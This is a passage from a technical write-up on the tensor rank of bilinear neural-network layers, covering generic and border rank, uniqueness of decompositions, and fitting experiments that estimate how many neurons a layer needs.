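An untied neuron has $3 \times 512 = 1{,}536$ weights, but its contribution stays the same if we double $u_a$ and halve either $v_a$ or $w_a$. These two rescalings leave 1,534 free parameters, so the tensors that $m$ neurons can produce form a set of dimension at most $1{,}534\,m$. The space of all quadratic functions of this shape has dimension 67,239,936, which is larger than $1{,}534\,m$ whenever $m < 43{,}834$. The functions that a layer this narrow can compute have zero volume in that space, so almost every function in it needs at least 43,834 untied neurons.

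The same count works for tied neurons and for the CP rank of the weight tensor before symmetrising:

| What the terms must add up to | Coefficients | Free parameters per term | Terms by the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrised tensor, untied neurons | 67,239,936 | 1,534 | 43,834 |
| Symmetrised tensor, tied neurons | 67,239,936 | 1,023 | 65,729 |
| Weight tensor, rank-one terms | 134,217,728 | 1,534 | 87,496 |

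A width of 2,048 is far below all of these. The tensors that our layer's neurons can form make up a set of at most 3.1 million dimensions, under 5 per cent of the dimensions of the full space. The gap grows with layer size. For a bilinear layer with the shape of LLaMA-3-8B's MLP layers, the untied count is about 2.8 million neurons, while the actual width is 14,336.

The value in the last row of the table comes from a theorem. The generic rank of a tensor shape is the CP rank that almost every complex tensor of that shape has, and for $I \times I \times I$ tensors Borsoi and colleagues give it as $\lceil I^3/(3I-2) \rceil$. Real tensors can have several ranks with positive probability, but the smallest of these equals the generic rank. The other two rows give only proven lower bounds, so the true generic rank could be higher.

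Single-output quadratics show how far off the count can be. With 512 inputs they have 131,328 coefficients, and a tied neuron has 512 free parameters, so the count suggests 257 neurons. Almost every symmetric matrix has rank 512, so the right answer is 512. The count fails because some of the parameters do no work. For any angle $\theta$,

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = (x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta)^2 + (x_1\sin\theta - x_2\cos\theta)^2,$$

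so one can rotate a pair of neurons without changing the function.

Algebraic geometers call such cases defective. For single-output layers of tied neurons, the Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem lists them all: quadratics in three or more inputs, and four cases of degree three or four with at most five inputs (Massarenti and Mella, 2025, *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*). *Most secant varieties of tangential varieties to Veronese varieties are nondefective* (2015) covers untied neurons. Arefin and colleagues use these results to show that, outside the exceptions, the generic atom rank at degree three and above is $\lceil N/d \rceil$ for tied neurons and $\lceil N/(2d-1) \rceil$ for untied ones, where $N$ is the number of coefficients. Untying therefore saves roughly half the neurons for a typical function of any degree. The saving by a factor of $k$ in the last section applies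 to specially built functions.

Much less is known about layers with several outputs. The tied case corresponds to Segre–Veronese varieties, and *Tangential varieties of Segre-Veronese surfaces are never defective* (2018) describes the problem for these varieties as solved only in a few cases.

### Random weights need every neuron

Even though 2,048 is far below the generic rank, a layer's exact rank doesn't show how many of its neurons do useful work, because a layer with random weights already needs all of its neurons. The proof below is our own and uses standard facts about secant varieties (sets of sums of a fixed number of atoms, together with their limits).

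Let $\Sigma_m$ be the set of all symmetrised tensors that $m$ untied neurons can produce, together with all limits of such tensors. We allow complex weights. Since a neuron can have zero output weights, each set contains the one before it:

$$\Sigma_1 \subseteq \Sigma_2 \subseteq \Sigma_3 \subseteq \dots$$

If $\Sigma_{m-1} = \Sigma_m$, then adding a neuron to any tensor in $\Sigma_{m-1}$ would give another tensor in the same set. Repeating this step would allow any number of neurons to be added without leaving the set, so $\Sigma_{m-1}$ would contain every tensor. Each set must therefore be strictly larger than the last until the sets fill the whole space.

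$\Sigma_{m-1}$ is also the solution set of some polynomial equations in the tensor's entries. Because $\Sigma_m$ is strictly larger, at least one of these equations fails for some layer with $m$ neurons. Written in terms of the layer's weights, that equation sets a polynomial equal to zero. The polynomial isn't zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a set of weights with zero volume. If we draw the weights of $m$ neurons from any continuous distribution, their tensor lies outside $\Sigma_{m-1}$ with probability one, so layers with fewer neurons can't compute the same function or get arbitrarily close to it.

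The parameter count guarantees that $\Sigma_{2047}$ doesn't fill the space, so the argument covers our layer. The argument doesn't depend on the count being accurate. *Tangential projections and secant defective varieties* (2007) describes the same nested chain, and *Non-Secant Defectivity via Osculating Projections* (2016) treats each secant variety as irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into separate algebraic pieces. Irreducibility is a geometric version of the step from one failed equation to a conclusion about almost all weights.

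Full exact rank in a trained layer is therefore not evidence that the network learned to use its neurons densely, because the layer already had full rank before training. Training could reduce the rank, for instance by driving some neurons exactly to zero, but even tiny random noise in the weights would restore it. For example, if 1,024 of a layer's 2,048 neurons are exact copies of the other 1,024, the atom rank is at most 1,024. Adding independent random noise of about one part in a million to every weight raises the atom rank to 2,048 with probability one, although the function hardly changes.

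An exact rank well below the width would be informative, since random weights almost never produce one. In practice, the useful measure is how closely fewer neurons can approximate the layer.

### When other neurons could do the same job

A function that needs $m$ neurons may still have many different sets of $m$ neurons to choose from. The four-input function from the last section is an example. We paired the eigenvector $q_1$ with $p_1$, but pairing it with $p_2$ works equally well and gives

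$$f(x) = (2x_1+x_2+x_3+2x_4)(x_1+2x_2+2x_3+x_4) + (x_1-x_4)(x_2-x_3).$$

On the input $(1,2,0,1)$ this is $6 \times 6 + 0 = 36$, as before. The function gives no reason to prefer one pair of neurons over the other, so it would be a mistake to treat either pair as the function's true parts.

Tensors with three or more slots usually leave less freedom. The oldest condition for uniqueness is Kruskal's. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number $k$ such that every choice of $k$ columns is linearly independent. Collect the neurons' vectors as the columns of three matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$, with Kruskal ranks $k_U$, $k_V$ and $k_W$. If

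$$k_U + k_V + k_W \ge 2m + 2,$$

the weight tensor has only one CP decomposition with $m$ terms, apart from reordering the terms and rescaling the vectors within each. Random $512 \times m$ matrices with $m \ge 512$ have Kruskal rank 512, so the condition becomes $1{,}536 \ge 2m+2$, or $m \le 767$. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove a version for tied neurons that compute $r$-th powers,

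$$r \ge \frac{2m - k_W}{k_U - 1},$$

which gives the same limit of 767 at $r=2$.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but far from necessary. According to Borsoi and colleagues, a random CP decomposition of an $I \times I \times I$ tensor is unique whenever it has fewer than $\lceil I^3/(3I-2)\rceil - 1$ terms. For $I=512$ that allows up to 87,494 terms, so the weight tensor of 2,048 random untied neurons determines those neurons.

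The layer's function, however, determines only the symmetrised tensor. Swapping $u_a$ and $v_a$ in one neuron changes the weight tensor but not the function. If an untied neuron's two input directions aren't parallel, the symmetrised tensor's CP decomposition is also never unique, because the difference-of-squares identity from the last section gives a second way to write that neuron's part as two rank-one terms. Uniqueness theorems for CP decompositions therefore don't apply directly to what an untied layer computes. The relevant question is whether the symmetrised tensor determines the neurons' effective atoms.

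A short argument settles uniqueness for narrow layers. Suppose a layer has at most 256 neurons, its input directions (up to 512 of them) are linearly independent, and its output directions are linearly independent too. The interaction matrix for an output direction $q$ is a weighted sum of the neurons' matrices, and its rank is exactly twice the number of neurons with nonzero weight. It therefore has rank two only when a single neuron produces it. Now take any other layer of the same width that computes the same function. Its output directions must also be independent, so for each of its neurons we can choose a $q$ that picks out that neuron alone. The resulting interaction matrix has rank two, so it must come from a single neuron of the first layer. The two layers therefore have the same neurons, up to order, scaling and swaps of $u_a$ with $v_a$.

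At width 2,048 this argument no longer applies. *From non Defectivity to Identifiability* (2019) and *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (2022) show that, under further conditions on the set of atoms, uniqueness follows if the parameter count is accurate for slightly more terms than the decomposition has. One can test the count by checking whether the matrix of derivatives of the tensor with respect to the weights has the largest possible rank. These results make uniqueness seem likely for 2,048 random untied neurons, but the theorems above don't settle it.

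Usevich and colleagues show that a network of tied power neurons with more neurons than it needs has infinitely many representations at that width. A unique representation therefore uses the fewest neurons possible. However, a representation with the fewest neurons possible need not be unique, as the rotating squares show.

Most recent work on identifiability (whether a network's function determines its weights) concerns tied neurons. Massarenti and Mella prove identifiability for power networks of any depth with at least two outputs, provided that the power in each hidden layer is at least $2n-1$, where $n$ is the layer's width. A layer of width 2,048 would need a power of at least 4,095, and for squares the theorem covers only hidden layers with a single neuron. Usevich and colleagues cover squares too. They show that if a network has at least two outputs and its layers never widen, then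 for almost every choice of weights, only finitely many non-equivalent sets of weights give the same function. Their proof reduces the question to pairs of successive layers.

Even that reduction doesn't rule out exceptions. In one of their examples, two networks both compute $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2$ and $(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2$. One network's first layer squares $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the other's squares $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. The whole network isn't unique, even though each pair of successive layers is unique in isolation. For ReLU networks, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that no such reduction to pairs is possible, because the outputs an early layer can produce affect which neurons in a later layer ever switch between active and inactive. The polynomial results may therefore not extend to ReGLU.

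If a layer's decomposition is unique, no other set of the same number of neurons can compute the layer's function. This doesn't make the neurons meaningful, because a decomposition into random neurons can also be unique.

### Border rank and the missing best approximation

The singular value decomposition orders a matrix's rank-one parts by size, and keeping the largest $r$ gives the best rank-$r$ approximation. A tensor, however, may have no best rank-$r$ approximation.

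The monomial $x_1^{k-1}x_2$ shows why. It needs $k$ tied neurons, but consider the two tied neurons in

$$P_\varepsilon(x) = \frac{(x_1 + \varepsilon x_2)^k - (x_1 - \varepsilon x_2)^k}{2k\varepsilon} .$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, $P_\varepsilon$ approaches $x_1^{k-1}x_2$. At degree three the difference is easy to see:

$$P_\varepsilon(x) = x_1^2x_2 + \tfrac13\,\varepsilon^2 x_2^3 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error term is $0.0033\,x_2^3$ and the output weights are $\pm 1.67$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error is a hundred times smaller, but the output weights are ten times larger. No pair of tied neurons has zero error, so every pair can be improved on, but reducing the error toward zero requires ever larger output weights that nearly cancel.

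The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms that can approximate it to any accuracy. With fewer terms, the error cannot fall below some positive value. When the number of terms is at least the border rank, the error can be made as small as we like, but it can reach zero only if the number of terms is also at least the exact rank.

At degree $k$, exact computation can take up to $k$ times as many tied neurons as untied ones, but Arefin and colleagues prove that the tied border rank is at most twice the untied border rank. The sum of ten cubic monomials from the last section takes 10 untied or 30 tied neurons to compute exactly. Twenty tied neurons can approximate it to any accuracy, but with 19 the error always stays above some positive bound.

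Quadratic functions with one output don't have this problem, because their exact and border ranks are equal. With two outputs the problem returns. In *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* (2008), de Silva and Lim give a sequence of rank-two tensors whose limit has rank three. As a bilinear layer, their example computes

$$F(x) = \big(x_1x_4 + x_2x_3,\;\; x_1x_2\big).$$

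Three untied neurons compute $F$, one for each product. Two can't, since they would have to produce both outputs from the same two products, and the only single product among the weighted combinations of these outputs is $x_1x_2$ (up to a constant). But let one neuron compute $n\,(x_1 + x_3/n)(x_2 + x_4/n)$ with output direction $(1, 1/n)$, and let another compute $-n\,x_1x_2$ with output direction $(1,0)$. Their sum is

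$$\Big(x_1x_4 + x_2x_3 + \tfrac1n x_3x_4,\;\; x_1x_2 + \tfrac1n(x_1x_4+x_2x_3) + \tfrac1{n^2}x_3x_4\Big),$$

which approaches $F$ as $n$ grows. At $n=100$ the first output is off by $x_3x_4/100$, and each neuron contributes about $100\,x_1x_2$ to it with opposite signs.

De Silva and Lim prove that the set of three-way tensors with no best rank-two approximation has positive volume, so a randomly chosen tensor has a nonzero chance of being one. Measuring error differently doesn't prevent these failures. Whenever tensors of a fixed rank converge to one of higher rank, some of their terms grow without bound. The limit's rank can be higher by any amount.

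A trained layer may thus have no best approximation with 1,000 neurons. Limiting the size of the weights solves this problem. Arefin and colleagues show that, with any finite cap on the total size of the terms, a best approximation exists and a target of higher exact rank stays a positive distance from it. A statement of how many neurons a function needs should therefore specify an allowed error and a limit on the size of the weights.

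### Estimating the rank of a given layer

Computing a CP decomposition is NP-hard in general, as Borsoi and colleagues note, so no known algorithm handles every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the tensor's size. Some cases are easy, though. Take 512 tied neurons with independent input directions, and pick two random output directions. The interaction matrices are $Q_1 = U D_1 U^\top$ and $Q_2 = U D_2 U^\top$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal. Then

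$$Q_1 Q_2^{-1} = U\, D_1 D_2^{-1}\, U^{-1},$$

and the eigenvectors of this matrix are the neurons' input directions. One eigenvalue computation recovers every neuron. With 2,048 neurons the method breaks down, because $U$ has more columns than rows and therefore no inverse.

Flattening the weight tensor gives a lower bound on its rank. We rearrange the $512\times512\times512$ tensor into a matrix with 512 rows, one per output, and $512^2 = 262{,}144$ columns, one per pair of inputs. Each neuron contributes a matrix of rank one, so the layer needs at least as many neurons as the rank of the flattened matrix. That rank can't exceed 512, the number of rows. Flattening therefore can't show that the layer needs more than 512 of its 2,048 neurons, even for random weights, where we know that all 2,048 are necessary. Using one of the input slots for the rows gives a weaker bound of at most 256,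 because an untied neuron contributes rank two to that flattening of the symmetrised tensor.

Upper bounds come from fitting. One chooses a smaller number of neurons and searches for weights that reproduce the tensor. Alternating least squares exploits the fact that the tensor is linear in each neuron's $u$, $v$ or $w$ while the other two stay fixed. It solves for the best $W$ with $U$ and $V$ held still, then for the best $U$, then for the best $V$, and repeats. Each of these is an ordinary least-squares problem, and no step increases the error. A program doesn't have to store the 67 million coefficients, either, because the inner product of two neurons' effective atoms depends only on their weights:

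$$(w\cdot w')\;\tfrac12\big[(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v') + (u\cdot v')(v\cdot u')\big].$$

Borsoi and colleagues report that local methods of this kind often perform well in practice. Their results are easy to over-read. A fit that reaches the limits of the computer's precision is good evidence that this many neurons are enough, though it may be approaching a limit that it can never reach. A fit that gets stuck proves nothing about rank, because of the bad local minima mentioned earlier. (The next section measures how often this happens.)

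The size of the fitted weights and the condition number both help to distinguish these cases. The condition number is the largest factor by which a small error in the tensor can grow when one solves for the neurons. It is the reciprocal of the smallest singular value of the matrix of directions in which the tensor moves as the neurons change, excluding pure rescalings. For $x_1^2x_2$, Arefin and colleagues obtained a condition number of 1.7 with one untied neuron and about 44 million with two tied neurons. The tied fit had a relative squared error of only $5.4\times10^{-12}$, but it relied on large terms that almost cancelled, as expected from border rank.

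Core consistency, a common check on fitted CP models, is less useful at these sizes. It fits a coefficient to every combination of a $u$, a $v$ and a $w$, and tests whether the coefficients for combinations that mix neurons are near zero. With 2,048 neurons in 512 dimensions, the vectors are linearly dependent, so many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Large mixed coefficients therefore don't necessarily mean that the number of neurons is wrong.

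### Why tensor-train compression measures something else

Tensor decompositions also appear in work on compressing networks, where "low rank" has a different meaning. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orús, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each row number and column number of a single weight matrix is split into several digits, turning the matrix into an array with, say, eight indices. A singular value decomposition separates the first row digit and column digit from the rest, another separates the next pair, and so on. The result is a chain of small tensors called a tensor train. The sizes of the links between them, called bond dimensions, determine how much storage the chain takes.

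Tensor trains avoid the difficulties above because each bond dimension is the rank of a matrix. Borsoi and colleagues describe their approximation as tractable and well-posed. But Hamreras and colleagues point out that bond dimensions aren't directly related even to the ordinary rank of the weight matrix. For example, the rows and columns of a $4\times4$ matrix can be numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each number split into its two digits. The bond dimension is then the number of terms needed to write the matrix as a sum of Kronecker products $A \otimes B$ of $2\times2$ matrices, in which each entry of $A$ multiplies a full copy of $B$. The identity matrix has rank 4 but bond dimension 1, since it equals $I \otimes I$. The matrix with a 1 in each corner and zeros elsewhere has rank 1 but bond dimension 4.

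Bond dimensions also depend on the order in which the neurons are stored. Suppose the identity matrix holds the input directions of four neurons, one per row. Swapping the last two neurons, along with their other weights, leaves the layer's function unchanged but raises the bond dimension of this matrix from 1 to 2. The rank of the layer's weight tensor stays the same because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. So if a tensor train stores a weight matrix in a tenth of the space, the matrix's entries follow a regular pattern under the chosen numbering, but a tenth of the neurons would not necessarily be enough.

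## Fits to targets whose rank is known

A fit may fail only because the optimiser got stuck, so we should first try fitting functions whose rank we already know. Arefin and colleagues ran many such fits to test their theorems. The fits are small, with two to eight inputs, and together take a few hours on an ordinary processor. Most use L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss and works well on small problems. They ran each fit from several random sets of starting weights and kept the best result.

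### Quadratic functions

The first targets were sums and differences of squares in eight inputs, such as $x_1^2+x_2^2-x_3^2-x_4^2$. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative squares, the theorem predicts a width of $n_++n_-$ for tied neurons and $\max(n_+,n_-)$ for untied ones. Arefin and colleagues tried six combinations of $n_+$ and $n_-$ and trained each layer on 256 random inputs. A quadratic function of eight inputs has only 36 coefficients, so a bilinear layer that matches the target on all 256 inputs matches it everywhere.

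For both types of neuron, the loss fell to machine precision (the smallest error that rounding allows) at the predicted width and stayed large with one neuron fewer. The best fit of $m$ tied neurons to $x_1^2+x_2^2-x_3^2-x_4^2$ reproduces $m$ of its four equal squares, which leaves $(4-m)/4$ of the sum of the squared coefficients as error. The fits with one, two and three neurons matched these values, with errors of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25.

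Theory suggests that quadratic targets are unusually easy to fit. *On the Impact of Overparameterization on the Training of a Shallow Neural Network in High Dimensions* (2023) analyses sums of positive squares trained on unlimited Gaussian data. In this setting, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) recovers the target when the trained layer has more neurons than the target. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) extended the analysis to limited data and a penalty on large weights. They found that training reaches the best possible solution above a threshold width but can stop at a higher loss below it. Part of their derivation relies on simplifications that they checked by simulation but didn't prove.

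### Too few neurons can look like enough

The cubic $x_1^2x_2$ has untied rank one, tied rank three and tied border rank two. Arefin and colleagues fitted its coefficients directly, which removes sampling noise. They made 27 fits for each row of the table below, some with a penalty on large terms.

| Neurons | Best loss | Largest term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 untied | $1.6\times10^{-29}$ | 1.00 |
| 1 tied | 0.556 | 0.385 |
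| 2 tied | $5.4\times10^{-12}$ | 83.2 |
| 3 tied | $1.5\times10^{-28}$ | 0.471 |

The loss is the squared error in the symmetrised tensor divided by that tensor's squared size, $1/3$. A term's size is its output weight multiplied by the lengths of its input directions.

We can check the tied rows by hand. A single cube along a unit vector $u$ lowers the squared error by at most $(u_1^2u_2)^2$, whose largest value is $4/27$. The remaining loss is $1 - \tfrac{4/27}{1/3} = 5/9$, or 0.556, so the optimiser found the best single neuron. For two neurons, the pair $(x_1\pm\varepsilon x_2)^3$ from the last section has terms of size about $1/(6\varepsilon)$ and a loss of about $\varepsilon^4/3$. Setting $\varepsilon=0.002$ gives terms of size 83 and a loss of $5.3\times10^{-12}$, almost exactly the fitted values, so the fit evidently followed the path on which the terms grow without bound. For three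 neurons, the largest term in the exact identity given earlier for $x_1^2x_2$ is $2\sqrt2/6 = 0.471$.

In later experiments, Arefin and colleagues counted a target as recovered when the loss fell below $10^{-10}$. By that standard, two tied neurons would be enough for $x_1^2x_2$, although an exact fit needs three. The main sign of a problem is that the terms in the two-neuron fit are more than a hundred times larger than those in the exact solution. Even this isn't conclusive, because the optimiser might have missed a good fit with smaller terms.

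A sum of two such cubics, $x_1^2x_2+x_3^2x_4$, has tied border rank four and exact tied rank six. The best tied losses were 0.5 with two neurons, 0.28 with three, about $10^{-10}$ with four and five, and $8\times10^{-16}$ with six. Both thresholds are visible in these losses, but telling them apart requires knowing that a loss of $10^{-10}$ can occur when no exact fit exists.

At higher degrees, the fits no longer show the exact threshold. The monomial $x_1^4x_2$ needs five tied neurons, but in a separate set of fits its loss stayed between about $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-10}$ for every width from two to seven. A tolerance of $10^{-6}$ would therefore give a count of two neurons, and a tolerance of $10^{-12}$ would give more than seven. Longer training didn't help much. When Arefin and colleagues reran stalled fits for five times as many steps, the losses stayed within 10 per cent of their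 earlier values.

Ordinary networks have similar paths. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes pairs of neurons whose input directions merge while their output weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. If each neuron applies a function $\sigma$ to its weighted sum, the pair approaches

$$c\,\sigma(w\cdot x) + (v\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma'$ is the derivative of $\sigma$. The second part is a gated neuron. For $\sigma(z)=z^3$ it equals $3(w\cdot x)^2(v\cdot x)$, which is an untied cubic neuron, so the two-neuron fit to $x_1^2x_2$ is a special case. The loss falls extremely slowly along these paths, which may be why the extra steps made so little difference.

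### Random polynomials

The targets so far were chosen to separate tied from untied neurons. To test less convenient functions, Arefin and colleagues drew 14 polynomials with random coefficients, of degree three to six in two to five inputs. They recorded the smallest width at which at least one of 32 restarts brought the loss below $10^{-10}$.

In 18 of the 28 cases (14 polynomials, two types of neuron), this width equalled the generic rank predicted by theory. In the other ten it was one neuron higher. Cubics in five inputs are a demanding test because they are one of the exceptions where the parameter count gives the wrong rank. It gives seven tied or four untied neurons, but the generic ranks are eight and five. The fits gave eight and five for both cubics. The loss was at least $2.5\times10^{-4}$ with one neuron fewer and below $10^{-15}$ at the predicted width, so fitting can detect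 a difference of one neuron in problems this small.

In the ten cases above the prediction, the fits don't show whether the polynomial needs more neurons than the generic rank or the optimiser failed.

The fits took one to two times as many tied neurons as untied ones, which roughly matches the saving that generic ranks predict. For example, one quartic in three inputs took six tied neurons or three untied ones.

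### Enough neurons can look like too few

To find out how often the optimiser misses a solution, Arefin and colleagues built targets from three neurons and kept the weights. An exact three-neuron solution therefore exists for every target. They then made 60 fits from random starts at each width, with three inputs. The table gives the share of fits whose loss fell below $10^{-10}$. (Tied and untied layers had different targets, so their columns are not a direct comparison.)

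| Degree | 3 tied | 3 untied | 4 untied | 5 untied | Best loss, 3 untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 80% | 92% | 100% | $1.2\times10^{-20}$ |
| 4 | 42% | 17% | 65% | 88% | $2.4\times10^{-18}$ |
| 5 | 77% | 0% | 2% | 0% | $1.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| 6 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | $8.1\times10^{-9}$ |

At degrees five and six, none of the 60 fits with three untied neurons recovered the target. Someone without the original weights would see 180 failures in a row at degree six and might well conclude that the function needs more than five neurons.

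Extra neurons didn't reliably help either. Arjevani and colleagues show that once a layer is wide enough for small weight changes to move its polynomial in every direction, bad local minima can exist only at exceptional weights where some directions can't be reached. Their result is for tied neurons, but the same argument works for untied ones. Five untied neurons are wide enough at degree five with three inputs, but all 60 fits at that width still failed, either because they approached exceptional weights or because they hadn't finished converging.

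Some of these failures matter only if we require the exact rank. The loss is a squared error, so the best three-neuron fits had coefficient errors of about 0.01 per cent at degree six and about 0.4 per cent at degree five. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, both would have given the correct rank of three.

Other failures are large. The function $x_1^3x_2+x_3^3x_4$ needs two untied neurons, one per product. In one run, all eight restarts ended at a loss of 0.25, but in a longer run, ten of 40 restarts found the exact solution. If a quarter of starts succeed, eight in a row will fail about one time in ten. If only 5 per cent succeed, 60 in a row will fail about one time in 20.

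### Recovering a trained layer

A polynomial with random coefficients may be a poor model of what a network learns, so Arefin and colleagues also fitted layers, called students, to a trained SwiGLU layer, called the teacher. This procedure is known as distillation. The teacher had eight inputs, eight outputs and eight untied neurons. It had been trained to imitate a fixed random network, with a fairly high relative squared error of 0.295. That error doesn't affect the test, because the students were fitted only to the teacher.

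Each student trained on 4,000 Gaussian inputs. The table gives the median error on 4,000 new inputs over three random starts. An untied neuron has 24 weights and a tied one has 16, so the students in the last column have as many weights as those in the first.

| $m$ | $m$ untied | $m$ tied | $1.5m$ tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.00087 |
| 10 | 0.00014 | 0.075 | 0.0011 |
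| 12 | 0.000008 | 0.00087 | 0.00061 |

Eight untied neurons can reach an error of exactly zero by copying the teacher's weights. But the median student with eight untied neurons had an error of 0.10, and students first reached the chosen threshold of 0.001 at width ten. One of the three students at that width still had an error of 0.075. Six further restarts at width eight lowered the best error there to 0.00275, still above the threshold, and the other five had errors between 0.07 and 0.15. A researcher who used these fits to estimate how many neurons the function needs would get ten, although eight are enough.

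In the row for $m=8$, twelve tied neurons fitted the teacher about a hundred times more accurately than eight untied neurons did, even though the teacher itself consists of eight untied neurons. This difference comes from the optimiser and is not evidence that tied neurons suit the function better.

Such failures also occur in much simpler cases. Four tied SwiGLU neurons can compute $x_1x_2$ exactly, but in one experiment the fits stalled at a loss near $10^{-3}$. In another experiment with the same width and target, the median loss was $5.5\times10^{-13}$.

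### Comparisons with equal numbers of weights

Untied neurons have more weights than tied ones at the same width, so a comparison at equal width favours them. Comparing networks with the same number of weights is more useful to someone designing a network, and the results of that comparison are mixed.

For the product $x_1x_2$, two untied SwiGLU neurons and four tied ones reached losses near $5\times10^{-13}$. For $x_1^2x_2$, which neither type can compute exactly, four untied neurons with 36 weights reached a loss of $4.0\times10^{-4}$. The loss for eight tied neurons with 40 weights was about eleven times as high, at $4.4\times10^{-3}$.

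In the distillation tests, Arefin and colleagues also used a teacher made of tied SwiGLU neurons and one made of ordinary tanh neurons. At equal width, the tied students' errors were on average 12 per cent higher than the untied students' with the SwiGLU teacher and 6 per cent higher with the tanh teacher. With the same number of weights, they were 33 and 22 per cent lower, respectively.

Another comparison used Adam, an optimiser common in deep learning, to train students to match teachers with four SwiGLU neurons and one output. When the teacher's neurons were untied, untied students did better with roughly 34 to 68 weights, and tied students did better with fewer or more. When the teacher's neurons were tied, tied students did better at every size. Recovery was still a problem with Adam. Untied students had a median relative error of 0.019 at the teacher's width and 0.006 with twice as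 many neurons.

Tied neurons can also have an advantage unrelated to rank. A single tied neuron fitted the pure power $x_1^k$ to machine precision, while a single untied neuron did worse because training first had to align its two input directions.

These results support the theorems about exact width, but they are weak evidence about which layer a language model should use. The largest student had 18 neurons, most comparisons used only two to four seeds, and nearly all the targets were synthetic. The experiments that used inputs all used Gaussian ones. Nobody trained a language model, which Arefin and colleagues name as a next step.

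### Why fits at the right width fail

The same difficulty occurs with ordinary neurons, not just in multiplicative layers. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained students with exactly as many neurons as their teachers, using 50 random starts per teacher. The share of students that reached the exact solution fell with the number of neurons in the teacher and rose with the number of inputs. Teachers were easiest to recover when their input directions were spread far apart and their output weights had both signs, and hardest when their neurons pointed in similar directions and had the same output sign.

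In a simplified model with two neurons, Sandbrink and colleagues observed one of the traps, in which both student neurons converge to the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched. In another common failure, a ReLU neuron's switching point moves beyond the data, so the neuron is on for every input or off for every input. Bilinear neurons can't fail this way because they have no switching point. Replacing gradient flow with Adam didn't raise the success rate, but letting the output weights learn faster and the biases more slowly did.

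The success rate depends on the function, so no fixed correction can convert the width at which fits succeed into the width the function needs. Two functions of equal rank could give quite different estimates.

A more promising approach is to fit an overly wide layer and then remove the redundant neurons. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) trained several students much wider than the teacher and looked for neurons that recurred across students. They merged each group of matching neurons into one, discarded the rest and fine-tuned the result. For one teacher with four neurons, none of 20 students of width four reached zero loss, but training wider students and clustering their neurons gave an exact solution with four neurons.

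The method recovered 118 of 150 synthetic teachers using students four times as wide as the teacher. It found the exact number of neurons in 111 of these and at most four too many in the other seven. Martinelli and colleagues also tested networks trained to classify images. The recovered width was within 10 per cent of the teacher's in ten of 15 cases, but 92 per cent too high for a ReLU network trained on CIFAR10. Recovery was hardest for teachers with at least as many neurons as inputs. Language-model layers are usually in that range (LLaMA-3-8B has 3.5 neurons per input), but these experiments are far too small to show whether the pattern holds at that size.

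The method doesn't carry over directly to bilinear layers. With many ordinary activation functions, a wide student that matches the teacher exactly must contain a copy of every teacher neuron, up to changes of sign or scale. The method relies on this property, which squares don't have. The function $x_1^2+x_2^2$ needs only two tied neurons, but three also compute it if their input directions are 120 degrees apart and each has output weight $2/3$. Like the pair of squares in the last section, all three can rotate together without changing the function, so separately trained students could compute exactly the same function and share no neurons for a clustering method to find.

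## Decomposing the weights of small trained networks

The fits in the last section began with a function and looked for neurons that compute it. A trained bilinear layer already has neurons, and its weights give the symmetrised tensor exactly, so one can take the tensor apart without running the network on any data. Pearce and colleagues did this for small image classifiers with two methods, neither of which is a CP decomposition. A layer with two inputs, two outputs and two untied neurons is enough to show the differences. Its neurons compute

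$$h_1 = x_1(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = x_1(x_1-x_2),$$

and its outputs are

$$y_1 = \tfrac12(h_1+h_2) = x_1^2, \qquad y_2 = \tfrac12(h_1-h_2) = x_1x_2 .$$

The weights themselves are a CP decomposition with two terms, one for each neuron.

### Eigendecomposition of one output

The first method starts from a chosen output direction $q$. In a classifier, a natural choice is the direction the final linear layer uses to compute the score for one class, such as the digit 5. The method then forms the interaction matrix $Q$ for that direction and uses its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $e_i$ to write the score as $\sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$, as in the theorem on quadratic functions. Finally, it sorts the terms by the size of $\lambda_i$ and keeps the largest.

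In the example, the matrix for $y_1$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, 1, with eigenvector $(1,0)$. The matrix for $y_2$ has eigenvalues $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

The eigendecomposition has several advantages over a CP decomposition. A standard routine computes it quickly, and it is unique when the eigenvalues all differ. Keeping the $r$ largest terms gives the best rank-$r$ approximation of $Q$, whereas a tensor may have no best rank-$r$ approximation. The eigendecomposition also makes a simple output easy to recognise. In the example, neither neuron computes $x_1^2$, but the spectrum (the list of eigenvalues) of $y_1$ shows that $y_1$ needs only a single square.

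A CP decomposition, by contrast, lets outputs share neurons. The eigendecompositions of $y_1$ and $y_2$ contain three squares in total, although two neurons compute both outputs. Pearce and colleagues show how to reassemble the tensor from the eigenvectors of many output directions. This gives a CP decomposition into tied terms, but ten class scores with 300 inputs could produce 3,000 terms, even if the layer has only 300 neurons.

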